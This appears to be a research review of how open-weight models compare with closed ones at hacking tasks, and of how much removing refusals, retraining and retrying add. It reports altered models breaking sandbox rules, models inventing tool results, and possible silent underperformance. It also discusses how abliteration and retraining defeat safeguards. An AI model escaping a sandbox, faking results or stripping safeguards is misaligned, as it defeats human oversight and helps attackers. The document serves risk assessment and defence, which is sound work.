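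Kimi K3 had come much closer to American models on general benchmarks than on hacking tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, a model trained on such answers would see few examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible, but the assessment didn't test it, and Moonshot might instead have put less effort into hacking skills.

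### Why months and success rates differ

How far open models trail can be measured by how many months ago a closed model did what an open model does now, or by how much higher the best closed model's success rate is today.

A model can have a short lag in months but a large gap in success rates, as GLM-5.2 did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in between. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. If no company had released a stronger closed model that spring, the lag would still have been four months, but the success rates would have been almost equal.

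AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it in July, so open models were about three months behind by date of first success. But Kimi K3 succeeded in one run out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The three-month gap is useful for knowing when the public first gets a capability, but judging whether it works reliably requires the success rates.

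Success rates also depend on how hard the tasks are. CAISI tries to correct for this with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's charts, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving any given task. The difference in success rates depends on how hard the task is. If the stronger model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and the weaker model's are 1 to 10. The weaker model then succeeds about 9% of the time, a gap of 41 percentage points. On a much easier task, where the stronger model's odds are 1,000 to 1, the weaker model's are 100 to 1, so both succeed at least 99% of the time and the gap nearly disappears. The same happens on very hard tasks, because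 both models almost always fail.

This is probably part of why open models look so good in some companies' tests. When most models score above 80% on a test, their scores are little help in predicting which of them would do better against a strong target.

The formula assumes that hacking ability is a single quantity, which isn't quite true. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but on a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on those tasks, so it trailed on both tests, but by different amounts. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the scale using ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error.

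Whether a low success rate protects anyone depends on whether the attacker can try again. If Kimi K3 really completes The Last Ones one time in ten, and the runs are independent, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. The profit-seeking attacker whom Zhuo and colleagues describe would therefore lose little by using the less reliable model against weak networks. Repetition helps much less with the browser exploits, where Kimi K3 never reached the highest level at all. (Zero out of 41 doesn't prove that it never could. A true rate of up to about 7% could produce that result.)

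### What an attempt costs

Most open models are cheaper to use, which makes repeated attempts more attractive. At the advertised prices AISI used for its range runs, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which is a fairer measure because it excludes money spent on failures.

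The independent researcher dualuse found a similar difference in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*. A full pass through a set of hacking scenarios cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7. The researcher argues that people who use these models usually run out of money before they reach a fixed token limit. If that's right, tests with equal token limits understate what a cheap model can do on a given budget.

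| What the money bought | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens (AISI) | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: about $1.19 | Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $85 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve (AISI) | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
| One attempt on a simulated company network (Vals) | DeepSeek: $2 to $3 | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: $17 to $46 |
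| One confirmed flaw (A Security) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $0.81; GLM-5.3: $10.49 | $9.54 to $31.85 |

Most of the saving comes from DeepSeek. A range run with GLM-5.2 costs about half as much as one with Opus. In A Security's test, GLM-5.3 cost slightly more per flaw than the cheapest closed model. A Security's figures leave out the cost of discovery and reporting, so a full scan would cost more with any of the models.

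Another limitation is that AISI used the prices DeepSeek and Z.ai charge to run the models on their own servers, where the companies can see the requests. Open models are worrying because attackers can run them privately, but that means buying or renting hardware, and the cost per run then depends on how much of the time the hardware is busy. A group that attacks constantly might get close to the advertised price, while someone who wants a single private run would pay far more than $1.19.

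A low price also doesn't help if the model can't complete the task. Each of V4-Pro's 70 runs for the price of one would still have to get past the steps where it usually stalls. On Zero Energy, the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. These sums are large next to $1.19 but small for control of a company's research network, so price alone seems unlikely to push a serious attacker towards a weaker model. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the newer of the two, so closed models can become cheaper for the same task too.

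### What the tests leave out

AISI and CAISI made little effort to get the most out of each open model, so their hacking tests could somewhat understate what these models can do. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a short prompt from Z.ai specifying how to lay out the answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower, even though the model was no worse at mathematics. Closed models might also gain from similar adjustments.

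The limits on tokens seem to have mattered less. AISI repeated the narrow comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models. This is less certain for the longer tests. On The Last Ones, each run ended after 100 million tokens, and in CAISI's ExploitBench runs, each model could send at most 300 messages per flaw. A model that makes slow but steady progress does worse under such limits than one that works fast, but an attacker could let a cheap model keep running.

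Ten runs are too few to measure a completion rate precisely. A model that completes The Last Ones 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of completing it once or not at all in ten tries, so Kimi K3's true rate may be much higher than one in ten, or lower. The difference in average steps, 17 against 28.5, is firmer evidence because it uses the progress made in every run. But the steps aren't equally hard, so this doesn't mean that Kimi K3 has 60% of the closed models' ability.

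The Last Ones also has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. This makes success easier for every model, so the absolute results overstate how well models would do on a real, defended network. The effect on the gap between open and closed models is less clear. An open model that needs ten attempts would set off more alarms than a closed model that needs two, and a competent security team might notice it by the third attempt. If so, the gap would be wider on a defended network than on the range. Neither institute has tested this with an open model.

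It's also unclear why open models stall. AISI points out that a model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or may lose track of a long plan, and its step counts can't distinguish the two. Clark's explanation is close to the second. He thinks the wider gap on the range suggests that open models do well on familiar kinds of task but generalise poorly when they have to combine skills. CAISI has some evidence for this from ordinary programming. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, even though CAISI considers the two similar at hacking. AISI is more cautious and treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges.

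### Open models as released

Both institutes tested open models in the form their developers released. CAISI says it did not test any version with its built-in safeguards removed. This may be a serious omission, because the unrestricted copies matter most for a public baseline.

Removing refusals might not have changed these scores much, because the models mostly cooperated with the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a victim. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI easily got past these refusals. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

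These results don't show how well a refusal-removed copy would do. Editing or retraining a model can damage it, and most of the copies that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face are also compressed. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 too, but the compression was mild and Z.ai appears to use the same version. CAISI also checked that it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores, which uploaders may not do for their copies. The copies most people download may therefore be worse at hacking than the model CAISI tested.

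A refusal-removed copy of GLM-5.2 could also do better, but refusing less probably wouldn't by itself improve its results on ExploitBench, since the original didn't refuse any of the tasks that CAISI checked. The exception would be if the original held back without saying so, for example by giving up early or choosing a weaker exploit than it could build. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or stopped, which would miss a model that kept working but not as well as it could.

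## What removing refusals does to an agent's results

To measure how much a hacking agent gains when its model stops refusing, a tester has to run the stock model, as its developer released it, and a refusal-removed copy on the same tasks in the same agent framework. David and Gervais (2026) ran this comparison on four models in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. Two of the refusal-removed copies did much better than their stock versions and two did slightly worse, but refusals don't explain either result.

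### Four models and their altered copies

The models were Google's Gemma 4 in two sizes (31 and 26 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, David and Gervais used a copy that somebody else had altered to refuse less.

The experiment used 30 small security tasks built around programs with known flaws, six tasks of each of five kinds. The agent had to find the faulty function and name the cause, work out whether the faulty code could be reached in a running service, show that it had triggered the flaw (proof of trigger), show that a repaired version blocked it (patch verification), or write a report with advice on repairs. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they weren't supposed to affect anything else. A fixed automatic check decided whether each run had succeeded, so a convincing but wrong report didn't count.

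Each version of each model tried every task five times, for 150 runs per version. Stock Gemma 31B repeated the full set twice more with different instructions, bringing the total to 1,500. David and Gervais added 800 control runs on ordinary programming tasks, such as correcting a wrong condition or a formatting error, to check whether any difference was specific to security. The table combines their two sets of control tasks, for a total of 100 coding runs per version.

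| Model | Security tasks solved: stock | Security tasks solved: altered copy | Ordinary coding: stock | Ordinary coding: altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |

The Gemma results are unlikely to be due to chance. When David and Gervais paired the 31B model's runs by task and attempt, only the altered copy succeeded in 21 pairs, and only the stock model in one. Because five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, 150 runs provide less evidence than 150 separate tests would. David and Gervais therefore also compared the versions task by task. On this stricter test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time for the 31B model and 3% for the 26B model. Qwen's drop from eight successes to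 three could easily be due to chance. Llama's drop from five to none is statistically borderline, although other evidence shows that the altered copy was a worse agent.

### Why the altered Gemma did better

Refusals by stock Gemma don't explain this result. None of the 31B model's runs, stock or altered, contains a refusal, and David and Gervais found none in which the model held back an action.

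Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. If a model refuses a share r of its tasks and solves a share s of the rest, then

success rate = (1 − r) × s

Removing the refusals without changing anything else sets the refusal rate r to zero, so the overall success rate becomes s, the success rate on tasks the model attempts. A model that refuses 80% of its tasks and solves half of the others would go from solving 10% of all tasks to solving 50%. Stock Gemma 31B already had an r of zero, so removing refusals alone would have left its success rate at 0.7%, and the altered copy must have differed in some other way.

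The two versions differed in what they wrote after looking at the code. In one task, both read the right file, but the stock model named the wrong function, while the altered copy named the right one, identified the flaw and pointed to the code that caused it. Across all runs, the altered copy named the expected part of the program 81% of the time, compared with 41% for the stock model.

It is unlikely that stock Gemma, without ever refusing, did poorer work because the tasks looked illicit. If it had, at least one of the prompts that David and Gervais tried should have helped a little. When they told it that the work was local, defensive and authorised, it succeeded in none of 150 runs. Three other wordings, tested on ten of the tasks, also produced no success, and a prompt meant to reduce refusals left it at one success in 150.

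David and Gervais accept that removing restrictions has a specific effect on security work only if four conditions hold:

1. The altered copy succeeds more often than the stock model on matched runs.
2. The stock model refuses more, holds back more actions or leaves out more of the security work.
3. The stock model fails at steps that security work requires, and not just through poor planning or mistakes with tools.
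4. The two versions show no similar gap on ordinary coding.

Both Gemma models fail the fourth condition. The altered 31B copy gained 13 percentage points on security tasks but 39 on ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse. The second condition also looks doubtful for that model, because neither the original nor the altered copy refused anything. Qwen and Llama fail the first condition, because their altered copies did no better than the originals.

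Stock Gemma's zero scores on ordinary coding tasks are odd. Some of the tasks resemble the short exercises in standard programming benchmarks, and it's hard to believe that a 31-billion-parameter model from 2026 couldn't solve any in 100 runs. More likely, stock Gemma worked badly with this framework and the altered copy happened to suit it better. David and Gervais come close to this reading when they describe the result as a broad difference in capability under their framework.

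### A strict and a forgiving controller

Their test of the controller makes this more plausible. The controller is the part of the framework that reads the model's text and carries out the commands in it. The strict version accepted only correctly formatted commands. The forgiving version gave the model a list of files at the start, repaired two common formatting mistakes, and opened a relevant file if the model kept asking for that list. David and Gervais used the forgiving controller for all their main runs because formatting errors and repeated requests had been the stock models' main failures in the pilot runs.

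Both versions of Gemma 31B ran on ten of the tasks with each controller. Under the strict controller, all 50 of the stock model's runs ended as tool failures, while only one of the altered copy's 50 runs did, and 5 solved the task. Under the forgiving controller, neither version had any tool failures. The altered copy solved 10, but the stock model still solved none.

Stock Gemma kept failing after its tool errors disappeared, so the controller doesn't explain the whole gap. But a more lenient controller doubled the altered copy's successes without any change to the model, and another framework might get stock Gemma working too. Until someone tests stock Gemma in a framework where it can do ordinary coding, the jump from 0.7% to 14.0% is a poor estimate of what removing refusals adds.

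The gain also has little to do with attacking. Neither size of Gemma solved any proof-of-trigger or patch-verification task under any prompt or alteration, and neither did Qwen or Llama. The altered 31B copy's 21 successes all came from its 90 runs at finding flaws, judging whether they were reachable, and writing reports. In one proof-of-trigger run, it named the right file and function and wrote a plausible account of the flaw, which a defender could use, but it never produced the working check that the task required and an attacker would need.

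### Willingness, knowledge and success

When people call a model "uncensored", they may mean that it will answer anything, that it lost no knowledge when its refusals were removed, or that it works well as an agent. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Testers measure willingness by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it accepts. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of how terrorists might misuse AI, found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models. But in a larger survey by Sokhansanj (2025), cited by 10a Labs, 8,608 uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model labeled uncensored may still refuse some.

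Removing refusals usually does little damage to a model's scores on knowledge tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters before and after refusal removal. The largest change was a fall of 2.1 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 65.7% to 66.2%, a difference well within chance for a 1,000-question sample. Removing something at random from the same models changed their scores about as little. After Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss, it refused almost nothing but kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

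Neither kind of test involves using tools. The Llama pair shows how much can go wrong there:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Stock model | Refusal-removed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to answer | Trained to refuse harmful requests | Altered to refuse less |
| Knowledge-test score (MMLU) | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Agent runs labelled tool failures | 35 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Security tasks solved | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

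The knowledge score comes from a different altered copy than the one David and Gervais tested, so the table doesn't describe a single model. It does show that a knowledge test can miss this kind of failure. An MMLU answer is one letter, and the scoring used only the first A, B, C or D in a reply of at most four tokens. A model could lose much of its ability to write correctly formatted commands and still choose the right letter. An agent has to write such commands repeatedly, and the altered Llama mostly failed at this even with the forgiving controller.

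Small losses also build up over a long run. If a model formats 99% of its commands correctly and can't recover from a mistake, it will get through 30 commands about 74% of the time. At 95%, it will get through them only about 21% of the time, although a test with one command per question would show a difference of just four points. Real agents can often recover from errors, so they lose less than this, but reliability still matters more in a long attack than in a test of single commands.

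On single requests, willingness and success are much more closely linked. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked stock and abliterated versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite safe programs with a common database flaw, to create training examples for software that detects flaws. On longer programs, the stock 7B model refused 73% of the requests and produced the flaw in 22% of cases. The abliterated version refused none and succeeded in 90%. The stock model succeeded at about 81% of the requests it accepted, so the formula above predicts most of the rise.

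The 14B model refused every request before abliteration. Afterwards it succeeded in 88% of cases on longer programs and 97% on shorter ones. Someone who tested only the original version might have concluded that it couldn't do the task. The 3B model seldom refused even before abliteration, and removing refusals didn't improve its results. Its success rate on longer programs went from 32% to 25%, a difference within the variation between runs. It lacked the skill to do the task reliably, and often failed by copying the safe program and adding only a comment, or by editing the wrong part.

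David and Gervais also tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, as one of their four models. Removing its refusals made it four times as successful on Carleo and colleagues' longer programs, but no better, and possibly worse, in the agent tests. The two studies used different altered copies, and Carleo and colleagues rejected any copy that failed a quality check, which people who upload models may not do. The tasks also differed, because rewriting a program takes one good reply, whereas the agent needed a series of correct steps. Removing refusals helps when a model has been refusing and can already do the rest of the job.

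Even the refusal rate depends heavily on the task. On shorter programs, the stock 7B model refused only 5% of requests of the same kind and succeeded in 94% of cases, so there was nothing left for abliteration to improve.

Removing refusals can also change unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares 21,600 forecasts of whether Polish shares would rise or fall, made by original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model. The original models never refused to make a forecast, so any difference was a side effect. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Gemma also became less confident, while Qwen became more confident.

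A hacking agent constantly has to judge whether a step worked and whether to carry on, so a shift in optimism or confidence could change its results. The shift could make the agent more persistent, or make it stop too early because it believes it has succeeded. The opposite effects on Gemma and Qwen are also a reason to expect results to differ between models, and David and Gervais found that they did.

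### What this implies for leading open models

Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of this kind for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or the newest DeepSeek models, which matter most for a public baseline. David and Gervais tested far weaker models, so their results might not apply to these. A stronger model's refusals may hide more skill, as the 14B Qwen's did, but a careless edit may also reduce its skill more.

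Another weakness of the study is that the same person released both altered Gemma models, so the two large gains aren't fully independent evidence. Different people also compressed the stock and altered versions of the 26B model, and any of these people could have changed more than the model's refusals. David and Gervais acknowledge this and don't treat the copies as clean tests of cause and effect.

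Why the agents failed is also uncertain. Two AI reviewers relabelled 120 of the Gemma runs without seeing the original labels. They agreed well with each other about which runs had succeeded, but matched the original labels only 37% and 47% of the time. Nobody checked the Llama labels this way. It is still hard to dispute that the altered Llama did poorly, because it also scored 0.21 out of 5 on an automatic check of whether it had read the right file and named the relevant evidence, compared with 2.80 for the stock model.

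An attacker would also have reason to worry about control, since they may not want an agent to do things they never asked for. The altered 26B Gemma broke the sandbox's safety rules in 5.3% of its runs, and the altered Llama did so in 3.3%. These rules banned actions such as trying to leave the sandbox or contact outside systems.

Refusals hardly hindered the leading open models in the tests by AISI and by UK AISI and CAISI, so the formula suggests that removing them would improve those models' results only a little. If a model refuses 5% of its tasks and solves 20% overall, removing the refusals and changing nothing else would raise its solve rate to about 21%.

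Removing refusals could help much more when someone openly states a criminal purpose, because GLM-5.2 usually refused those requests. But the same model worked on exploits when the request didn't mention a victim, so a copy without refusals would add convenience for that person more than ability.

A badly altered copy leaves the public baseline unchanged, because everyone can still use the stock model. The evidence so far fits the view that a lack of skill limits open models as hacking agents more than refusals do, but the only matched agent tests used models too weak to test that view well.

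### Making refusals harder to remove

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested how well seven defences, including one of their own, protect refusals in eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They ran five known attacks on each defended model and measured how much it then complied with harmful requests.

A low harm score can be misleading, because a model that produces gibberish is harmless too. Brugere and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan Chase, therefore calculate

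score = (1 − harm) × behaviour × knowledge kept

Behaviour is the lowest of three scores: the share of replies that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Knowledge kept is the model's MMLU score after the defence divided by its score before, capped at 1.

The results for a defence called AMRA show why the score needs all three parts. On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA cut average harm from 0.50 to 0.06, the lowest of any defence. But only 53% of the model's replies addressed the question, and it kept only 85% of its knowledge score. Its overall score is 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85, or about 0.42, lower than the 0.47 the same model scored with no defence. On Llama 3.2 1B, another defence brought harm close to zero, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests.

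INSEP, the new defence, averaged 0.80 over the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. Two of the seven defences averaged less than no defence. INSEP's score also fell less than those of the other defences when Brugere and colleagues counted only the most damaging attack on each model.

The comparison probably overstates INSEP's advantage somewhat. Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP specifically to resist one of the five attacks, and none of the rival methods had equivalent training. They also ran the rivals with default settings. A search for better settings raised one rival's score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.76, much closer to INSEP's 0.86. They did not test an attacker who adapts the attack to the defence, as a determined one would.

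Retraining defeated every defence that Brugere and colleagues tried. On Llama 3.2 1B, a short retraining attack produced a harm score of 0.73 in the undefended model and between 0.71 and 0.79 in the defended ones. With the INSEP defence, the model scored 0.15 under the worst of the attacks that edit weights directly, but 0.72 after retraining. Brugere and colleagues treat retraining as a separate threat and left it out of their ranking because it didn't distinguish the defences from one another. That's a reasonable way to rank defences against abliteration, but an attacker can use retraining instead.

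Developers can therefore make the cheapest way of removing refusals less reliable, at least on small models. This would mostly hinder people who alter a model themselves. Sokhansanj found that 5% of the producers he identified accounted for 60% of the uncensored models in his survey, so many users presumably rely on a few uploaders. If one of these uploaders can retrain a defended model, other users can download the result.

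*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares several recent open models with their predecessors and finds that refusals are not uniformly harder to remove from the newer models.

Brugere and colleagues tested willingness and knowledge, but didn't run the attacked models as agents. A defence might fail to preserve refusals and still leave an attacker with a model that can't use tools, like the altered Llama. They would score that defence as a failure, even though the model would be of little use for hacking. A defence that makes a model slightly less reliable with tools could also hurt honest users of agents without lowering the model's MMLU score.

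## How much the framework and further training add

Besides removing a model's refusals, someone who downloads it can train it on hacking tasks, build a better agent framework around it, or let it try again each time it fails. If these steps brought open models level with closed ones, tests of open models as released would badly understate the public baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls on developers to test a maliciously retrained copy before they release a model's weights, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what the model could do.

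### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as this attacker would, using OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

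OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, then tested it on a separate set from professional competitions and on five cyber ranges, four of which it rated easy and one medium. The retrained model did slightly better than the original on the competition tasks, but the difference was within the error bars, so the training may have had no effect. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. No version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on any of the hacking tests.

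This comparison used the version of o3 available to customers, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. Wallace and colleagues used the unreleased helpful-only version for biology. The concern that an unreleased model made the baseline too high therefore doesn't apply to the hacking results.

The same kind of retraining made gpt-oss much better at biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser well. Neither change helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference. The retrained model didn't try the browser in 74% of cases, and what it found there helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

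Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model ran slow commands without accounting for the tool's time limit, formatted tool calls incorrectly, made poor use of hints, dropped promising approaches too early, and sometimes guessed the answer instead of working it out. An agent can identify the right flaw to exploit and still fail in these ways. More hacking practice doesn't directly fix these problems. OpenAI had also already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so it had probably already made the easy improvements.

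Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had a reason to be satisfied with a small gain, but Wallace and colleagues list ways they may have fallen short. Their training set was fairly small and contained no real zero-days, and their framework was simple, although earlier research had found that dividing the work among several agents can improve results. The study is therefore better evidence about extra training than about what a skilled team could achieve with a better framework. Its scores are also out of date, since Kimi K3 has completed a 32-step range.

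### A large gain for less than $36

Three months before OpenAI's study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gain from far less effort. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model, initially solved 58% of a set of high-school hacking tasks in a single try. Eight hours of computing on one data-centre graphics processor, costing less than $36, raised its success rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The model had no help from people or a stronger model.

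Wei and colleagues compared five ways to use the computing time: more tries, longer runs, letting the model revise its instructions after a failure, training it on its own successes, and letting it redesign the agent's workflow. Revising the instructions worked best, because the agent could avoid its last mistake on the next try. Longer runs helped less and less, since the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

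Training on just 33 successful runs also improved results on tasks the model hadn't seen. But when Wei and colleagues trained the model for longer, its attempts became more alike, so extra tries were less useful.

| | Wallace and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
| Test tasks | Professional competitions | High-school competition |
| What the starting score counts | Success in any of 12 tries | Success in a single try |
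| Effort | Simulated attacker with at least $1 million for computing | Less than $36 of computing |
| Gain | Within the error bars | More than 40%, or about 23 percentage points |

Much of the difference comes from how the two teams counted. Wei and colleagues compared success after several tries with success after one, so their gain includes tasks that the unimproved model could already solve some of the time. If that model had a 58% chance of solving each task, a second try would raise its score to 82%, though real tasks vary in difficulty, so the increase would be smaller. OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of 12 tries succeeded, so its starting score already included most of the gain from retrying.

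The gain in percentage points depends on the starting score too. A 40% relative improvement adds 23 points to a score of 58% but four points to a score of 10%, which is as much as any of OpenAI's additional methods achieved. Luck and persistence also help more on easy tasks. A model that usually knows how to solve a high-school puzzle but sometimes makes a careless mistake will solve it on a later try, whereas one that can't do a necessary step of a professional task will keep failing.

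Weaker models also seem to benefit more from training. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 486 successful runs by larger open models. The training raised their scores by as much as 9.9 percentage points. The best of the three solved 31.9% of its test tasks on the first try, roughly level with DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models that had produced the training runs. OpenAI's similar attempt with gpt-oss brought no improvement.

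Further training raises the public baseline only if it improves one of the best open models, not if it helps a smaller model catch up with a larger open one. Nobody appears to have published a successful attempt to improve GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 this way.

### How far repeated attempts go

Trying again needs no training at all. If an agent has a chance p of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

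1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 50.

The formula works for a single task, but it overestimates the success rate when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of its tasks and can't do the other half at all. Its average is also 5%. After 50 tries at each task, it will have solved nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so its score will be about 50% instead of the 92% given by the formula, and further tries will add almost nothing.

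In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 two passes through 104 web-hacking tasks. It solved 70 each time. If it had been equally likely to solve every task on each pass, it should have solved about 93 at least once. It solved 81, because many of the tasks it failed on the first pass were ones it failed again on the second.

Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how many tries gpt-oss would need on the professional tasks. They replaced k with k^α, where α is a number estimated from the test results:

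1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When α is 0.5, 100 tries count as only 10 independent ones. They estimated from their fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to reach a 75% success rate. They call this estimate naive, and it extends the curve far beyond the number of tries it was based on, so the true number could be very different.

Whether anyone can make 367 tries depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that change with every attempt. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can start again from the same state as often as they like. A live company network may lock an account after several wrong passwords, block the attacker's address or alert a security team. The target then changes between tries, so the tries aren't independent and p may fall each time.

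There may also be no second try. Suppose the agent still succeeds 5% of the time, but each failure carries a 20% risk that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. If d is that risk, the chance of ever getting in is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

The attacker's chance of success is then about 21%, no matter how many times they try, compared with 92% for 50 tries without defenders. The 20% is an invented figure, but the example shows that even moderately good monitoring can remove most of the benefit of repeated attempts.

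Monitoring helps less against an attacker who will accept any victim and can move on to the next network. An attacker who can copy the target's software can also practise in private and save the live attempt for a method that works. Wei and colleagues include this kind of rehearsal among the threats that testers should consider, although they expect it to take more computing time than trying again.

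### Local models on practice targets

*Let It Hack* (Lewis and Kanta, 2026) tested what stock open models could do on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. Its framework divided an attack into stages, gave each stage its own agent, and ran without human help once started. The target was a practice machine with many deliberate flaws, most of which an attacker can exploit in one step. Ten of the documented flaws suited a text-only agent. An attempt counted as a success if the agent gained full administrator access.

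Seven of the 15 models completed the test. Lewis and Kanta report that the two best, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, each found four of the ten flaws. However, their results table seems to include an undocumented flaw in the 32B model's four, so it may have found only three of the original ten. The 14B model took about 10 hours and the 32B model about 47. A third model of similar size ran for 27 hours and found nothing.

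Many of the failures resemble those of gpt-oss. Two models made up results instead of running tools, another kept repeating its first step, and a fourth could only give a person instructions for doing the work by hand. Lewis and Kanta think refusals may have stopped some models, but they didn't test versions with refusals removed.

The researchers conclude that local models seem to compete well with commercial ones. This is hard to judge because they compared their results with other researchers' scores on other targets, rather than running a commercial model on the same machine. Guides to the machine's flaws are also easy to find online, so the models were probably trained on them, and the agents could search the internet. The flaw that the official guide doesn't list is better evidence of skill.

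Brandon McGrath of the security firm TrustedSec tested six local models with almost no framework in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026). Each model had two basic tools, with no memory or planning aids, and tried each of eight short tasks on a practice website 100 times. Success rates ranged from 85.4% for the worst model to 98.5% for the best, above the 60 to 70% McGrath had expected.

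These scores are high partly because the tasks were simple. Some came with step-by-step instructions, and every model had prior knowledge of the practice website. McGrath had also planned three harder tasks, in which the agent had to extract data from a database in a series of dependent steps. The one model he tried on them failed all 256 runs, and he dropped these tasks from the final benchmark.

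Another problem was that McGrath's automatic checks looked only at the result. On one of the eight tasks, the models succeeded 98.5% of the time, but they nearly always got in by an easier route than the one he meant to test. On a task that he later removed, none of one model's 69 successes used the intended method. The checks could also make models look worse than they were. McGrath removed some tasks that no model could have solved with the tools he provided.

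He suspects that a weaker model in a good framework may outperform a stronger one with minimal tools. As partial support, he mentions that Anthropic's coding agent solved all the tasks in less than 10 minutes. But that agent had both a stronger model and a better framework, so either could explain its success.

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) ran three open and four closed models on 50 capture-the-flag tasks, using the same framework for each model. In this framework, several agents share the planning and the work. The open models solved 8%, 22% and 28% of the tasks, and the closed models solved between 40% and 76%. A good framework evidently didn't make up for the weaker models of 2025.

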